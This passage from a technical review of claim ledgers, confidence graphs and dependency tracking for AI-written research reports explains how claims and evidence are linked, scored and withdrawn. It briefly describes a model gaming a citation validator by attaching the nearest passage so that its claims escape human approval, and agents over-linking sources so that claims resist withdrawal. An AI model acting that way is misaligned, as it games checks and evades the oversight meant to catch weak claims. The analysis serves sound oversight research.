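| Rule coverage | All required subclaims and procedural steps are present | Nobody put a necessary step on the list |
| No hidden local conflict | Direct conflicts appear as rebuttals or attacks | The conflicting document was never retrieved |
| Complete provenance | Each AI-written node has its model, prompt, retrieved passages and human edits on file | The model made a bad inference |

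Citing Jeong's eye study for a claim about vaccines would satisfy the first condition. The revision loop might even encourage such citations. When told that a claim lacks a link, a model can pass the validator by attaching the nearest passage or dropping the claim. Moghaddam acknowledges that linking a claim to a source does not guarantee that the claim is correct.

Despite the emphasis on human oversight, people must approve only the claims labelled as assumptions. They can override or annotate other claims through the interface, but the validator accepts those with an evidence link. A model that attaches a poor citation to a claim therefore avoids the human approval the claim would need if it were correctly labelled as an assumption.

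Moghaddam presents worked examples and properties that follow from the design, but no measured test. A strong advantage of the design is that its conditions are simple enough for anyone to check. However, meeting those conditions does not show that a graph's arguments are good. Moghaddam leaves richer treatment of conflicting claims and uncertainty to future work.

### Combining confidence in several subclaims

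Some designers go further and attach a number to each node. Suppose a claim is true exactly when three subclaims are all true, and each has a probability of 0.9. If the subclaims are independent, the probability of the claim is their product:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

Subclaims are independent if learning whether one is true wouldn't change how likely the others are. In a research report they often aren't independent, because several may depend on the same dataset or answer key. If nobody knows how the subclaims depend on each other, the three numbers only give a range.

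At one extreme, the subclaims always fail together. There is then a 10% chance that all three are false, and the claim has a probability of 0.9. At the other extreme, no two ever fail at once, so the three 10% chances of failure add up to 30% and the claim has a probability of 0.7. In general, for n necessary subclaims with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(claim) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

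The range widens quickly as the number of subclaims grows.

| Necessary subclaims, each at 0.9 | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.590 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.349 | 0.9 |

With three subclaims, the product is close to the bottom of the range, but it isn't a lower bound, since the true probability could be 0.7. With ten subclaims, the individual scores provide almost no information about the whole unless somebody also studies how the subclaims are related.

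All of this assumes that the subclaims cover everything the claim needs. If the author forgot a fourth necessary subclaim, even the lower limit is too high.

### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) uses the product rule to estimate whether an AI agent has completed its task. Its four-step method needs only the record of one run, without the agent's internal probabilities or labelled training examples.

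First, a language model splits the claim "the agent completed its task" into subclaims that are each necessary and together sufficient. It can also restate a general claim in terms of the particular task. If the agent is repairing an averaging function that skips the last number, one subclaim might be that the repaired loop processes every intended item exactly once.

Next, the model links each of the lowest subclaims (the "leaves") to steps in the run and labels each link "supported", "undermined" or "unverified". A step where the agent runs the repaired function and gets the expected output supports the subclaim about the loop. If the agent then tries to run the full test suite and gives up because some software won't install, those steps count as unverified. The "unverified" label matters because agents often stop without confirming that their work succeeded, which leaves the result uncertain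 but doesn't show that it failed.

In the third step, a language model scores each leaf separately from 0 to 1. Finally, a program multiplies the leaf scores to get the confidence in the original claim.

#### What the tests found

King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 agent runs from three benchmarks: SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), EnterpriseOps-Gym (office tasks such as human resources and email) and SkillsBench (long tasks with supplied instructions). The agents succeeded on about 73%, 39% and 49% of runs respectively. To calculate the calibration error in the table, runs are sorted by confidence into ten equal groups, and the gap between confidence and the actual success rate is averaged across them. AUROC is the chance that a successful run gets a higher score than a failed one, and guessing gives 0.5. Each cell gives three figures, in the same order as the benchmarks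 above.

| Method, all with Qwen-3.8 27B | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for one confidence score | 0.18 / 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.66 / 0.60 / 0.65 |
| The same, with advice to reason as a graph | 0.18 / 0.46 / 0.38 | 0.66 / 0.62 / 0.63 |
| Ask ten times whether the run succeeded | 0.24 / 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.54 / 0.62 / 0.60 |
| Token probabilities for the agent's last action | 0.10 / 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.47 / 0.61 / 0.46 |
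| Confidence Reasoning Graph | 0.09 / 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.57 / 0.62 / 0.65 |

The graph method had the lowest calibration error on all three benchmarks. It was not clearly better at telling successes from failures, and on software repairs it was worse than asking for a score. Runs from two other agent programs, Codex and Claude Code, showed the same pattern.

King and colleagues point out that good calibration alone is not very useful. A forecaster who gives every run 73% confidence on a benchmark where 73% succeed is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose which runs to check. The graph method can be compared with such a forecaster using the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. On the three benchmarks, giving every run the benchmark's success rate would score about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25, while the graph method scored 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24. The comparison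 is somewhat unfair to the method, which isn't given the success rates in advance. Still, it suggests that the method mostly provides a sensible average level of confidence and fairly little information about individual runs.

A further test separated the effect of building the graph from the effect of scoring its leaves and multiplying the scores. On 495 development runs, asking for one score without building a graph gave a calibration error of 0.38. Building the graph and then asking for one overall score gave 0.35, while scoring the leaves and multiplying gave 0.10. Most of the improvement therefore came from scoring the leaves and multiplying.

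The graph method may have reduced error partly because multiplying several numbers below 1 lowers the result, and models asked for one score were badly overconfident. A standard one-parameter correction, fitted on labelled runs, also reduced the error when models were asked for one score, from 0.49 to 0.16 on the office tasks. The graph method reached 0.07 with the same correction, so it kept an advantage, though a much smaller one.

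The product also did better than other ways of combining the same leaf scores. On the office tasks in the development set, its calibration error was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the lower limit of the possible range, 0.28 for the upper limit and 0.51 for the plain average. The average does badly because high scores on some subclaims can offset a low score on a failed one. These results support using the product as a practical estimate, but they do not show that the subclaims were independent.

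#### Whether the graphs are good arguments

King and colleagues also had three language models judge 50 graphs for each benchmark and estimating model. The judges found that only 14% to 59% of the restated claims in Qwen's graphs meant the same as the originals, depending on the benchmark and the judge. All three judged GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs more faithful than Qwen's, but its confidence scores were less well calibrated. On the office tasks, its average confidence was 0.15, although 39% of the runs succeeded.

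The model with the better scores produced the worse arguments, so good calibration is not evidence that the displayed reasoning is sound. This matters for a ledger because people would read the graph as well as the score.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent successfully enrolled an employee in health insurance. The main subclaims scored between 0.93 and 0.96, but the product of all the leaf scores was only 0.58. A reader could see from the graph that this moderate score came from many small doubts rather than one serious problem.

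In the other, the agent tried to give a support case an invalid status, and the system rejected it. The agent then corrected the status and completed the task. The graph recorded the rejection but left out the correction, so one subclaim scored 0.10 and the final confidence was 0.08. A reader could follow the low score to the cited step, find the correction just after it, and overrule the estimate. King and colleagues do not test how often people would do this.

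### Weighing support against attack

Multiplication works when a claim needs all of its subclaims, but a graph may also contain separate reasons for a claim and attacks on it. Unlike Dung's acceptance rules, weighted support-and-attack graphs give each node a starting strength between 0 and 1, then adjust that strength according to the nodes that support or attack it.

One such method is known as DF-QuAD. It combines the supporters of a claim, with strengths s₁ to sₙ, into a single number:

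s = 1 − (1 − s₁) × … × (1 − sₙ)

It combines the attackers into a number a in the same way. If b is the claim's starting strength, the new strength is:

b + (1 − b) × (s − a), if s is at least as large as a

b − b × (a − s), if a is larger

Suppose C1 starts at 0.5, the log supports it with strength 0.8 and the rerun attacks it with strength 0.7. The strength of C1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Somebody then objects, with strength 0.5, that the rerun used the wrong settings. The rerun falls to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and C1 rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.725. If the objection had a strength of 0.1, C1 would rise only to 0.585. A poor objection therefore has little effect, provided somebody has given it a low strength.

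Like a single support score, the formula gives the same result for balanced evidence as for no evidence, and it counts copies of one source as separate items. The result also measures strength on an arbitrary scale, so there is no reason to expect 72.5% of claims with a strength of 0.725 to be true.

Applying the formula to necessary subclaims would be a more serious mistake. Suppose a claim needs all three of its subclaims to be true, and they score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The product of the scores is 0.081, so the claim is probably false. DF-QuAD would treat the subclaims as separate reasons and give a combined score of 0.991. A graph therefore has to record which items are needed together and which are alternatives before a program can calculate anything useful from it.

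### False precision, missing objections and cost

*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an "illusion of rigor". One measure in safety engineering counts how many defeaters, or doubts about an argument, have been resolved, so 10|11 means ten of eleven. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* notes that the measure doesn't define how much confidence each answer should add. An author could therefore reach 10|11 by listing and answering ten trivial doubts while leaving the only important one unanswered.

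*Defeater Cards* proposes recording each defeater's severity, the assumptions behind it, and the reason for including or dismissing it. A reviewer could then see that the ten answered doubts were trivial. Another reply is to use fewer numbers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes calculating confidence as a research topic and says that in many cases people will judge whether the doubts are still significant, then call the confidence "adequate". "Adequate" is vague, but it is at least obviously a judgement. If a ledger uses numbers, showing the possible range and the weakest subclaim would be more honest than showing 0.729 alone.

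Missing objections are harder to deal with. Neither the product rule nor DF-QuAD can adjust for an objection that is not in the graph, and a graph with no attacks may describe a claim that survived a determined search for objections or one that nobody questioned. Assurance 2.0 addresses this by making the search part of the work. This should help, especially if somebody other than the author writes the counter-case, but people can still overlook the decisive objection.

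Clark and colleagues note that an earlier attempt, structured digital abstracts, faltered because authors had little incentive to formalise their claims and poor tools for it. They therefore let authors use ordinary language, start with a single attributed statement and add detail later. Language models make the drafting cheap. King and colleagues' method costs 4 to 7 cents per run, compared with average costs of 15 cents to $1.06 for the agent runs it assesses.

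Checking the graph may now take the most time, and the faults in Qwen's restated claims suggest that someone would have to do it. King and colleagues don't measure that time. A team could limit it by writing out warrants only where a claim goes well beyond its evidence. C4 would need a warrant, because a benchmark score is weak evidence about real software projects. For C1, a link to the log and a note about the answer key would usually be enough.

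## What happens to dependent claims when evidence is withdrawn

A graph of claims and evidence is useful when evidence is withdrawn, because it shows which claims relied on it. For example, a team may find that an evaluation log came from the wrong model, or a journal may retract a paper. The team then has to check whether the remaining evidence still supports each affected claim. Many claims have other support and should not be dropped, but a remaining link is not enough to keep a claim, because the evidence it points to may be worthless without the withdrawn item.

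### A claim with two ways to stand

Suppose the ledger also contains claim C5, that model M solves more than half of benchmark B. It depends on four items:

- r: the answer key of B is right.
- e1: an evaluation log shows a score of 62%.
- e2: a configuration file shows that the log came from M.
- e3: the report of an independent rerun names M and gives a score of 55%.

The log doesn't name the model, so e1 and e2 are enough only together. The rerun is enough by itself. Both routes need a correct answer key. In logical notation:

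C5 stands if r ∧ ((e1 ∧ e2) ∨ e3)

A support set is a group of evidence items that together are enough to support a claim. Claim C5 has two support sets, {e1, e2} and {e3}, and one required premise, r.

| Withdrawn | {e1, e2} | {e3} | Premise r | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Complete | Complete | Holds | Stands |
| e1 | Broken | Complete | Holds | Stands |
| e1, then e3 | Broken | Broken | Holds | Falls |
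| Only r | Complete | Complete | Gone | Falls |

In the third row, the configuration file e2 is still available, but without the log there is no score for it to identify. A ledger with three separate "supports" links would keep C5 at this point because one link remains.

### Doyle's justifications

Programs have done this kind of bookkeeping since the 1970s. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, traces it to Jon Doyle's master's thesis at MIT, which described a separate module that tracked beliefs for problem-solving programs. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, says that recording the reason for each belief lets a program update its beliefs step by step when somebody drops a hypothesis, and pinpoint the assumptions behind any belief.

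*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) outlines a system in which each statement has a node that is either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). A justification records one inference and has two lists of nodes, an inlist and an outlist. It is valid if every node on the inlist is in and every node on the outlist is out. A node is in if it has at least one valid justification.

C5 would have two justifications, one with r, e1 and e2 on its inlist and one with r and e3. When e1 goes out, the first justification stops being valid, but the second keeps C5 in. If e3 also goes out, C5 goes out too, and the program then checks whatever depends on C5. If the log turns out to be sound, the first justification becomes valid again and C5 comes back in without anyone repeating the argument.

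The outlist is for claims that hold unless some other claim is accepted. Claim C1, that M solves exactly 62%, could have the log on its inlist and "the rerun is sound" on its outlist. Accepting that the rerun is sound would put C1 out. If somebody then showed that the rerun used the wrong settings, C1 would come back in, much as a defended argument is reinstated in Dung's framework.

Doyle's program also rejects circular support. Suppose a report cites a blog post for a figure, and the blog post cites the report. Each would justify the other, but the program accepts neither until one has evidence from outside the circle.

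A node that is out may still be true. Doyle (1983) later called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name than "truth maintenance". It fits better because these programs track reasons but cannot check whether those reasons are true.

### De Kleer's assumption sets

Doyle's program holds one set of beliefs at a time. To learn what would happen without e3, somebody has to withdraw e3 and let the program relabel the nodes. De Kleer found this too restrictive for tasks such as finding faults in electronic circuits, where a program has to compare several possible explanations. His version works out in advance the conditions under which each statement holds.

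The conditions are sets of assumptions. De Kleer uses "assumption" for anything a program has decided to accept and may later drop, so an evaluation log can count as one. A set of assumptions is called an environment, and each statement has a label listing the smallest environments from which it follows. The label of C5 is:

{r, e1, e2}, {r, e3}

The set {r, e2, e3} would also do, but it contains {r, e3}, so the label leaves it out. C5 holds whenever the items currently accepted include every member of at least one environment in the label. The example then takes two comparisons:

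- Without e1, the accepted items are {r, e2, e3}. They include {r, e3}, so C5 stands.
- Without e1 and e3, the accepted items are {r, e2}. They include neither environment, so C5 falls.

A reviewer could run this test without withdrawing anything, and see which claims would lose their support before deciding whether to reject the log. The label also shows that r, the answer key that nobody has checked, is in every environment, so it is the only item whose loss alone would leave C5 unsupported.

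Labels pass along chains of claims. Suppose C6 is the claim that M beats model N on B, and it follows from C5 together with evidence f that N solves 40%. The program adds f to each of the two environments in C5's label and deletes any result that contains a smaller one. C6 gets the label {r, e1, e2, f}, {r, e3, f}, so it loses its support when e1 and e3 are both withdrawn, even though nobody linked it directly to either.

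The method also handles contradictions. If the evaluations that gave 62% and 55% used the same settings on a large benchmark, they can't both be accurate, and de Kleer's program would record {e1, e3} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that can't all be true. It would stop combining the two but keep reasoning from each separately. C5 follows from either one because both scores are above half, so a reader can rely on it before anyone settles which evaluation was right.

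Labels can become long. A claim that needs ten subclaims, each with two alternative items of evidence, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest environments. De Kleer argues that such cases are unlikely to arise by accident and that the method is practical with about 1,000 assumptions, but he warns that it does not suit every task. It saves work when a program needs to explore many possible answers, but adds work when the program needs only one.

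Sometimes the evidence is sound but the step from evidence to claim was a mistake. De Kleer advises against deleting such a step directly, because the program may already have used it to rule out combinations of assumptions and would then have to restore them all. Instead, he adds an extra assumption to any step that might need withdrawing, and rejects that assumption if necessary. The extra assumption serves much the same purpose as a warrant node in an argument graph.

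### The Transactional Research Ledger

Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch*, apply this logic to research by AI agents. Their Transactional Research Ledger stores runs, evidence, claims, decisions and manuscript statements. Each claim c has three lists:

- S(c), its support sets.
- R(c), its required premises, which it needs whichever support set it relies on.
- D(c), other things whose loss calls for a new look at the claim although they aren't evidence for it, such as a software version or a preprocessing script.

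The rule for whether a claim is "live" is:

Live(c) = (every item in at least one set of S(c) is live) ∧ (every item in R(c) and D(c) is live)

An evidence item is live if nobody has rejected or replaced it, the run behind it has not failed or become invalid, and every item it derives from is live. For C5, D(c) might contain the version of the scoring program. If the developer fixed a bug in that program, the version would change and C5 would become stale, even though nobody had disputed the log or the rerun.

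The list of required premises adds no logical power, because r could go into both support sets instead. Listing r once as a required premise makes it harder to leave it out of one set by mistake.

#### Checked provenance and scientific validity

The ledger grades each piece of evidence as proposed, accepted or provenance-verified. A claim gets the grade of the weakest item in its best complete support set, including any required premises. If e3 is provenance-verified but the answer key is only accepted, C5 is labeled "supported" rather than "verified".

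Kumar and colleagues separate four questions that the word "verified" could cover.

| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Do the files exist and match their recorded hashes? | A program |
| Did the run succeed, with its software environment on record? | A program |
| Does recalculating the result from the files give the recorded number? | A program, if somebody supplies the check |
| Is the experiment valid evidence for the claim? | People, outside the ledger |

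Evidence counts as provenance-verified if at least one of the first three checks passes and none fails. The log of a badly designed experiment can pass all three. Kumar and colleagues state that a verified claim is not necessarily true or well tested, but a casual reader of the label could easily think it is. The label "Provenance checked" would be safer.

#### Commit or rollback

Withdrawing e1 and e3 changes the records for both evidence items, C5, any decision based on them, and the manuscript sentences that state C5. If the program crashed halfway through, the ledger could show the evidence as rejected but the sentences as still sound.

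The ledger avoids this by treating the whole change as a transaction, as databases do. It applies the change to a private copy, works out the consequences, and checks eight rules. For example, every claim's stored status must match the status calculated from its evidence, and no active decision may cite evidence that is no longer live. If all the rules hold, the copy becomes the new version (a commit); otherwise, the ledger keeps the old version (a rollback).

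One rule requires checking that nobody else has changed the ledger in the meantime. In 500 trials, Kumar and colleagues had two writers each add a claim to the same starting version. When the second write simply replaced the first, one of the two claims was lost every time. When the program detected the conflict and reapplied the second change, both claims survived every time. They also interrupted a revision of 11 files at each of its 11 file writes, and the program restored the original files in every case.

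#### What the ledger leaves out

The ledger is more restrictive than the older programs in some ways. To restore rejected evidence or add a corrected replacement, somebody has to enter it as a new record and link it to the claims again. This is slower than Doyle's automatic recovery, but it prevents new evidence from inheriting links that nobody has reconsidered. The ledger also has no outlists, so contrary evidence only marks a claim as "contested".

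The ledger also has no links from one claim to another. It cannot record that C6 depends on C5, so somebody would have to list all the evidence behind C5 again under C6. This seems a serious gap for research reports, whose conclusions often rest on intermediate claims.

Support is also all or nothing. A claim with five independent replications keeps its label after losing four of them, as long as the fifth is enough on its own and has the same grade. To know how well supported the claim is, a reader would still need to see the list of evidence.

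Speed is unlikely to matter for a single report. A revision took about two seconds in a ledger of 10,000 claims, each with its own evidence item and decision, and 65 seconds in a ledger of 100,000. Almost all of the 65 seconds was spent copying, checking and saving the whole ledger, while finding the affected claims took 0.2 seconds.

### Tests with complete and correct links

Kumar and colleagues wrote a program to generate 300 artificial research histories with known dependencies, then withdrew evidence from them. In 815 of these withdrawals, something else should have changed as a result. The full ledger identified every claim that lost its support, while a version with only simple "supports" links identified 20.5% of them.

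| Type of claim | Claims that should have fallen | Found with simple links |
|---|---|---|
| One sufficient item | 228 | 72.8% |
| Several items needed together | 417 | 0% |
| Alternative support sets | 88 | 0% |
| One item and a required premise | 215 | 0% |
| One item and a dependency that isn't evidence | 162 | 38.3% |

The zeros follow from the design of the test. Simple links treat every item as sufficient, so they can't record that a claim needs two items together, and the claim still stands when one of them is withdrawn. The 20.5% therefore depends on how often the generator produced each type of claim. If every claim had needed only one item, the figure would have been about 73%. Kumar and colleagues describe these results only as checks that the program follows its own rules.

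They also tested a rule, reconstructed from the description of EviGraph, that invalidates everything downstream of a withdrawn item. It caught every claim that should have been invalidated. Of the claims that had alternative support sets and should have remained valid, it wrongly invalidated 30.3%. These errors cause needless work but do not leave unsupported statements in a report.

Kumar and colleagues also compared the ledger with Doyle's and de Kleer's methods. They tested 900 withdrawals on each of four versions of the recorded graph, one correct and three with deliberate errors, and used a separate program to calculate the right answers for each version. Both classical methods matched the program's answers on all 3,600 withdrawals. The ledger matched on 3,551, including all 900 on the correct graph.

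In 25 of the 49 mismatches, a manuscript statement already lacked support for another reason, so its status didn't change and the ledger didn't list it as affected. In the other 24, the graph contained two different links between the same evidence and claim. The ledger can use only one of them, and it dropped a claim that the reference program kept. The second link was a deliberate error added for the test, so dropping the claim may not be a bad outcome, but the new ledger does handle fewer kinds of graph than the methods from 1979 and 1986.

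In a small pilot with ten events, the full ledger and support sets without transactions both got every case right, while simple links got six. Transactions therefore do not improve how well the ledger finds affected claims, but they ensure that all the changes reach the file together, with a history of who made them and why.

### Alternative support in data marketplaces

*Evidence-Carrying Contracts for Safe Claim Composition in Data Marketplace Workflows* (Bui, Le and Huynh, 2026) gives almost the same rule for companies that trade data. A claim such as "this exchange is admissible" may depend on the seller's right to supply the data, the buyer's purpose and the payment. Each stage of the sale has stated evidence requirements, and the overall claim can be no stronger than the weakest stage allows.

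When somebody revokes an item of evidence, a claim may keep its full strength only if another sufficient set of evidence excludes that item, is still active and meets all the requirements. In one example, a claim has two independent sets, {registry, lineage} and {audit, custody}, so it survives the loss of either. In another, the sets {a, b} and {b, c} overlap. Revoking item a leaves the second set intact, but revoking item b makes both sets insufficient, so just counting the sets would exaggerate how secure the claim is.

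Bui and colleagues tested 12 scenarios with revoked, expired, conflicting or out-of-scope evidence, including one in which the loss of evidence had to carry through to a dependent claim. Their program gave the expected answer in all 12. In six further tests, they revoked evidence that a stage required, and the program withdrew the full claim each time. Two policies deliberately designed to let missing evidence pass kept the claim in all six tests.

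A stage that loses its evidence becomes "unresolved" rather than "refuted". The rule also lets a service declare how long it may take to withdraw a claim after a revocation. This delay was zero in the tests, but a real service might need hours, during which readers would still see the old status. A ledger entry should therefore show when a program last recalculated its status.

Bui and colleagues wrote both the rules and the expected answers, so the tests only show that the code does what they intended. They also planted eight bugs to check whether the wider test suite could catch faulty code, and it caught all eight. But they acknowledge that no test of this kind can find a dependency that nobody declared.

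### Missing and false links

The same weakness affects every method in this section. Kumar and colleagues measured its effect by corrupting the links in their artificial histories and then withdrawing evidence. The table gives the share of unsupported manuscript statements that the full ledger still let through.

| Error in the recorded links | Unsupported statements let through |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
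| 5% of links missing | 17.2% |
| 10% missing | 24.2% |
| 50% missing | 80.9% |
| All items needed together recorded as separate supports | 57.1% |
| 10% false "supports" links added | 23.4% |
| 30% false "supports" links added | 61.2% |

Even a small share of missing links can affect many claims, because a claim may depend on several evidence items and a missing link to any one of them can stop that item's withdrawal from reaching the claim. If a claim depends on four items and each link independently has a 5% chance of being absent, the chance that at least one is absent is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A missing link between two evidence items can also stop a withdrawal from reaching claims further down the chain.

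Extra links also do harm, though less obviously. Suppose somebody links C5 to a press release that only repeats the 62%. The ledger treats the press release as a third sufficient source for C5, so C5 stays supported even if both e1 and e3 are withdrawn. An AI agent that links every vaguely relevant source to a claim would therefore make the claim harder to withdraw. Recording "needed together" as "each sufficient" also makes a claim harder to withdraw, even though every link connects the right two items.

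The ledger gives no warning of any of this. In a separate test with 10% of the true dependencies missing, it found no rule violations and calculated that no unsupported claims had got through, when 9.9% had. With 40% missing, the real figure was 40.7%, and the ledger still calculated zero.

Hidden common causes create a similar problem. If both teams used the same faulty scoring program, the log and the rerun are both unreliable. Kumar and colleagues suggest recording the shared item as a required premise or common origin, but this works only if somebody knows it is shared.

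Their guide for annotators, which is untested, includes a test for each link: if this item turned out to be invalid and everything else stayed the same, what would have to happen to the claim? An item gets a plain "supports" link only if it would be sufficient alone. Applied to C5, this would exclude the press release and put e1 and e2 into one set.

### Thirteen real corrections and an unperformed study

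Kumar and colleagues also tried the ledger on 13 real corrections from nine scientific software projects, including scanpy and scikit-learn. They reproduced the changed part of each program before and after the correction. A fix to TabPFN, for example, changed a predicted probability from 0.700 to 0.206.

For each correction, they entered the old output as evidence for a claim, replaced it with the new output, and checked the claim and a marked passage in a manuscript. In all 13 cases, the claim lost its support and the software flagged the passage as stale, and both recovered once the new evidence was in place. But the developers had made the links themselves, and a simple script stood in for an AI research agent. The result shows that the software can update dependent claims and passages when real outputs change, but not that an agent would have recorded the right links.

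One of the 13 also shows that a claim can lose its support and still be true. A correction to squidpy changed a p-value from 0.044 to 0.021. A claim that the result was significant at the 5% level would have been true before and after the correction. The ledger should still withdraw the claim's support until somebody checks the new value, because the links alone don't show whether the correction affects the claim.

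A proper test of the ledger is planned but has not taken place. It would use at least 60 corrections from at least 15 software projects, with real AI agents producing the outputs and claims. Two annotators who can't see the ledger's links would mark which evidence each claim needs and which claims each correction affects, and a third person would settle disagreements. Until this test is done, nobody knows how many links agents miss or invent in practice, so the error rates in the table can't be used to predict those in a real report.

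Agreement among annotators may matter as much as the agents' accuracy, because experts might reasonably disagree about whether a second experiment was necessary for a claim or merely reassuring, and the two answers produce different support sets. Kumar and colleagues plan to measure this agreement first. If chance-corrected agreement on whether a link exists falls below 0.6, they will report that the categories are not defined well enough. They have also designed a trial with 15 to 30 people to test whether the ledger helps reviewers find outdated statements, but nobody has run that either.

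## Expiry conditions written into the claim record

Withdrawing evidence updates the claims that depend on it, but somebody first has to notice that the evidence is out of date. An expiry condition helps by stating in advance what should prompt a new check.

### Dates, dependencies and outside events

There are three kinds of expiry condition. The table applies them to claim C1, that model M solves 62% of benchmark B.

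| Kind | Condition for C1 | How the change comes to light | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Check again by 1 December 2026 | A program reads the calendar | Anything that happens before the date |
| Change in a named dependency | The version of M, B or the scoring program changes | A program compares versions or hashes | Faults in items that have not changed |
| Outside event | The maintainers of B announce an error in its answer key | Somebody follows the announcements | Events that nobody reports or thought to list |

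A thorough entry for C1 would include all three conditions, and the claim would become stale as soon as any one of them was met. The date is mainly there to cover changes that the other two conditions miss.

The right expiry conditions also depend on the claim's wording. C1 is in the present tense, so a new version of M makes it doubtful. Claim C2, that M solved 62% in March 2026 with five attempts per problem, describes a past event, so a new version doesn't affect it as long as the entry identifies the version tested. An error in the answer key would affect both claims.

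### Expiry and status in Verifiable Credentials

W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* is a standard for digital credentials, such as a degree certificate or a driving licence. It has two optional date fields, *validFrom* and *validUntil*. If both are missing, the credential counts as valid indefinitely. This would be a risky default for a claim ledger, because an empty field could mean either that the claim can't go out of date or that nobody thought about it. Requiring either an expiry condition or a written reason for leaving it out would be safer.

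A licence also differs from a research claim in that its issuer decides when it expires. Nobody can decide when a benchmark score will stop being accurate, so an expiry date in a ledger should mean "check again by" rather than "false after".

An issuer may need to cancel a credential before its end date, so the standard also has a status field that points to current information kept elsewhere. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) defines one format for that information. The issuer publishes a long list of bits in which each credential has its own position. Anyone checking a credential downloads the whole list, which makes it harder for the issuer to track who is checking which credential. The format defines four purposes for a status entry.

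| Purpose | Effect on the credential | Reversible | Closest equivalent in a claim ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Nobody should accept it for now | Yes | The claim is stale and awaits a check |
| Revocation | It is no longer valid | No | Somebody has retracted the claim |
| Refresh | It stays valid, but an updated version is available | No | A newer version of the claim exists |
| Message | Depends on the message | Not specified | A note such as "under review" |

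Separating suspension from revocation would be useful in a ledger, since most expiry conditions only cast doubt on a claim. Longley and colleagues also point out that a credential's status may not apply to the fact behind it. If a university's digital signatures become insecure, it may revoke a graduate's digital certificate, but the graduate still has the degree.

The status information can be out of date. An optional field sets how long a reader may wait before fetching a new copy of the list. If the wait is 24 hours, a reader could accept a revoked credential for most of a day. A credential may also have conflicting status entries, and W3C leaves it to whoever checks the credential to reconcile them. In a ledger, the cautious choice would be to follow the most restrictive entry.

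### When a fact held and when somebody recorded it

Expiry involves two times. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) defines *valid time* as when a fact was true in the world and *transaction time* as when a database stored or changed it.

Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe their company's memory service for AI agents, which records both. Zep stores facts as links in a graph and gives each link four timestamps. Suppose the developer of M releases version 2 on 1 June, but nobody tells the agent until 10 June. The old fact, "the current version of M is version 1", would then have these timestamps:

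| Timestamp | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The fact began to hold | 1 January |
| Invalid | The fact stopped holding | 1 June |
| Created | Zep stored the fact | 5 January |
| Expired | Zep marked the fact as no longer holding | 10 June |

A report written on 5 June that calls version 1 the current version is wrong, but it matches what was on file that day. If the record gave only one date for the change, a reviewer could not tell whether the author ignored the update or it had not arrived yet.

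To find outdated facts, Zep has a language model compare each new fact with related older ones. If two facts contradict each other and overlap in time, Zep sets the end of the older fact to the start of the newer one. Always giving priority to newer information works well for software versions, but it could go wrong with the two scores on benchmark B. If the model treated them as a contradiction, Zep would record that the 62% score stopped being true when the 55% score came in, although M had not changed and the two teams disagree. MELD would keep both claims active.

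The timestamps also don't prompt anyone to check a fact. If nobody tells the agent about version 2, the old fact has no end date and looks current. Rasmussen and colleagues report that Zep answered 94.8% of questions correctly on one memory benchmark, against 93.4% for an earlier system. That score measures the whole service and doesn't show how often Zep puts an end date on the wrong fact.

Later systems handle replacement differently. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) reports that MemStrata replaces facts by deterministic rules, while APEX-MEM keeps everything and works out what has changed when someone asks a question.

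### Assay: tying a claim to the code it depends on

*Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) presents a program that automatically creates dependency conditions for claims about code. Suppose an AI coding agent claims that a module, meaning a directory of source files, passes its tests. The test result may no longer hold once somebody edits that module or any other module it uses. The program therefore stores the claim with a hash of all that code.

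Each entry in Assay's signed ledger also records who made the claim, when, and on what evidence. For a test run, the evidence includes the command, whether it succeeded, a hash of its output and the number of tests that ran. If the command fails, Assay keeps the entry and marks the claim as failed.

#### What counts as fresh

The *dependency cone* of a module is the module itself plus every module it depends on, directly or through other modules. Its cone hash combines the module's own content with the cone hashes of the modules it uses directly:

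H(m) = hash(content of m, H of each module that m uses directly)

Modules that depend on each other in a circle share one cone hash. A claim is fresh if the following holds for every module s that it covers, and stale otherwise:

H(s) now = H(s) when the evidence was collected

Tiwari and colleagues prove two results about this definition:

- Soundness: if any module in the cone has changed, the claim is stale.
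- Minimality: if no module in the cone has changed, the claim is fresh.

Soundness holds because a changed module gets a new hash, which feeds into the hash of every module that uses it, and so on up to the module the claim covers. Minimality holds because the list of dependencies comes from the files themselves. If no file in the cone has changed, the dependencies haven't changed either, and the same calculation gives the same hash. (Both results assume that two different contents never produce the same hash, which is extremely unlikely.)

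"Minimal" here refers to the content of the files. Correcting a typo in a comment also changes the hash, so the claim becomes stale even though the code behaves as before. Undoing the correction restores the old hash and makes the claim fresh again.

#### A small dependency graph

Suppose the scoring program for benchmark B has four modules. *Report* uses *score* and *plot*, *score* uses *parse*, and *plot* and *parse* use nothing else. The cone hashes are:

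H(parse) = hash(content of parse)

H(plot) = hash(content of plot)

H(score) = hash(content of score, H(parse))

H(report) = hash(content of report, H(score), H(plot))

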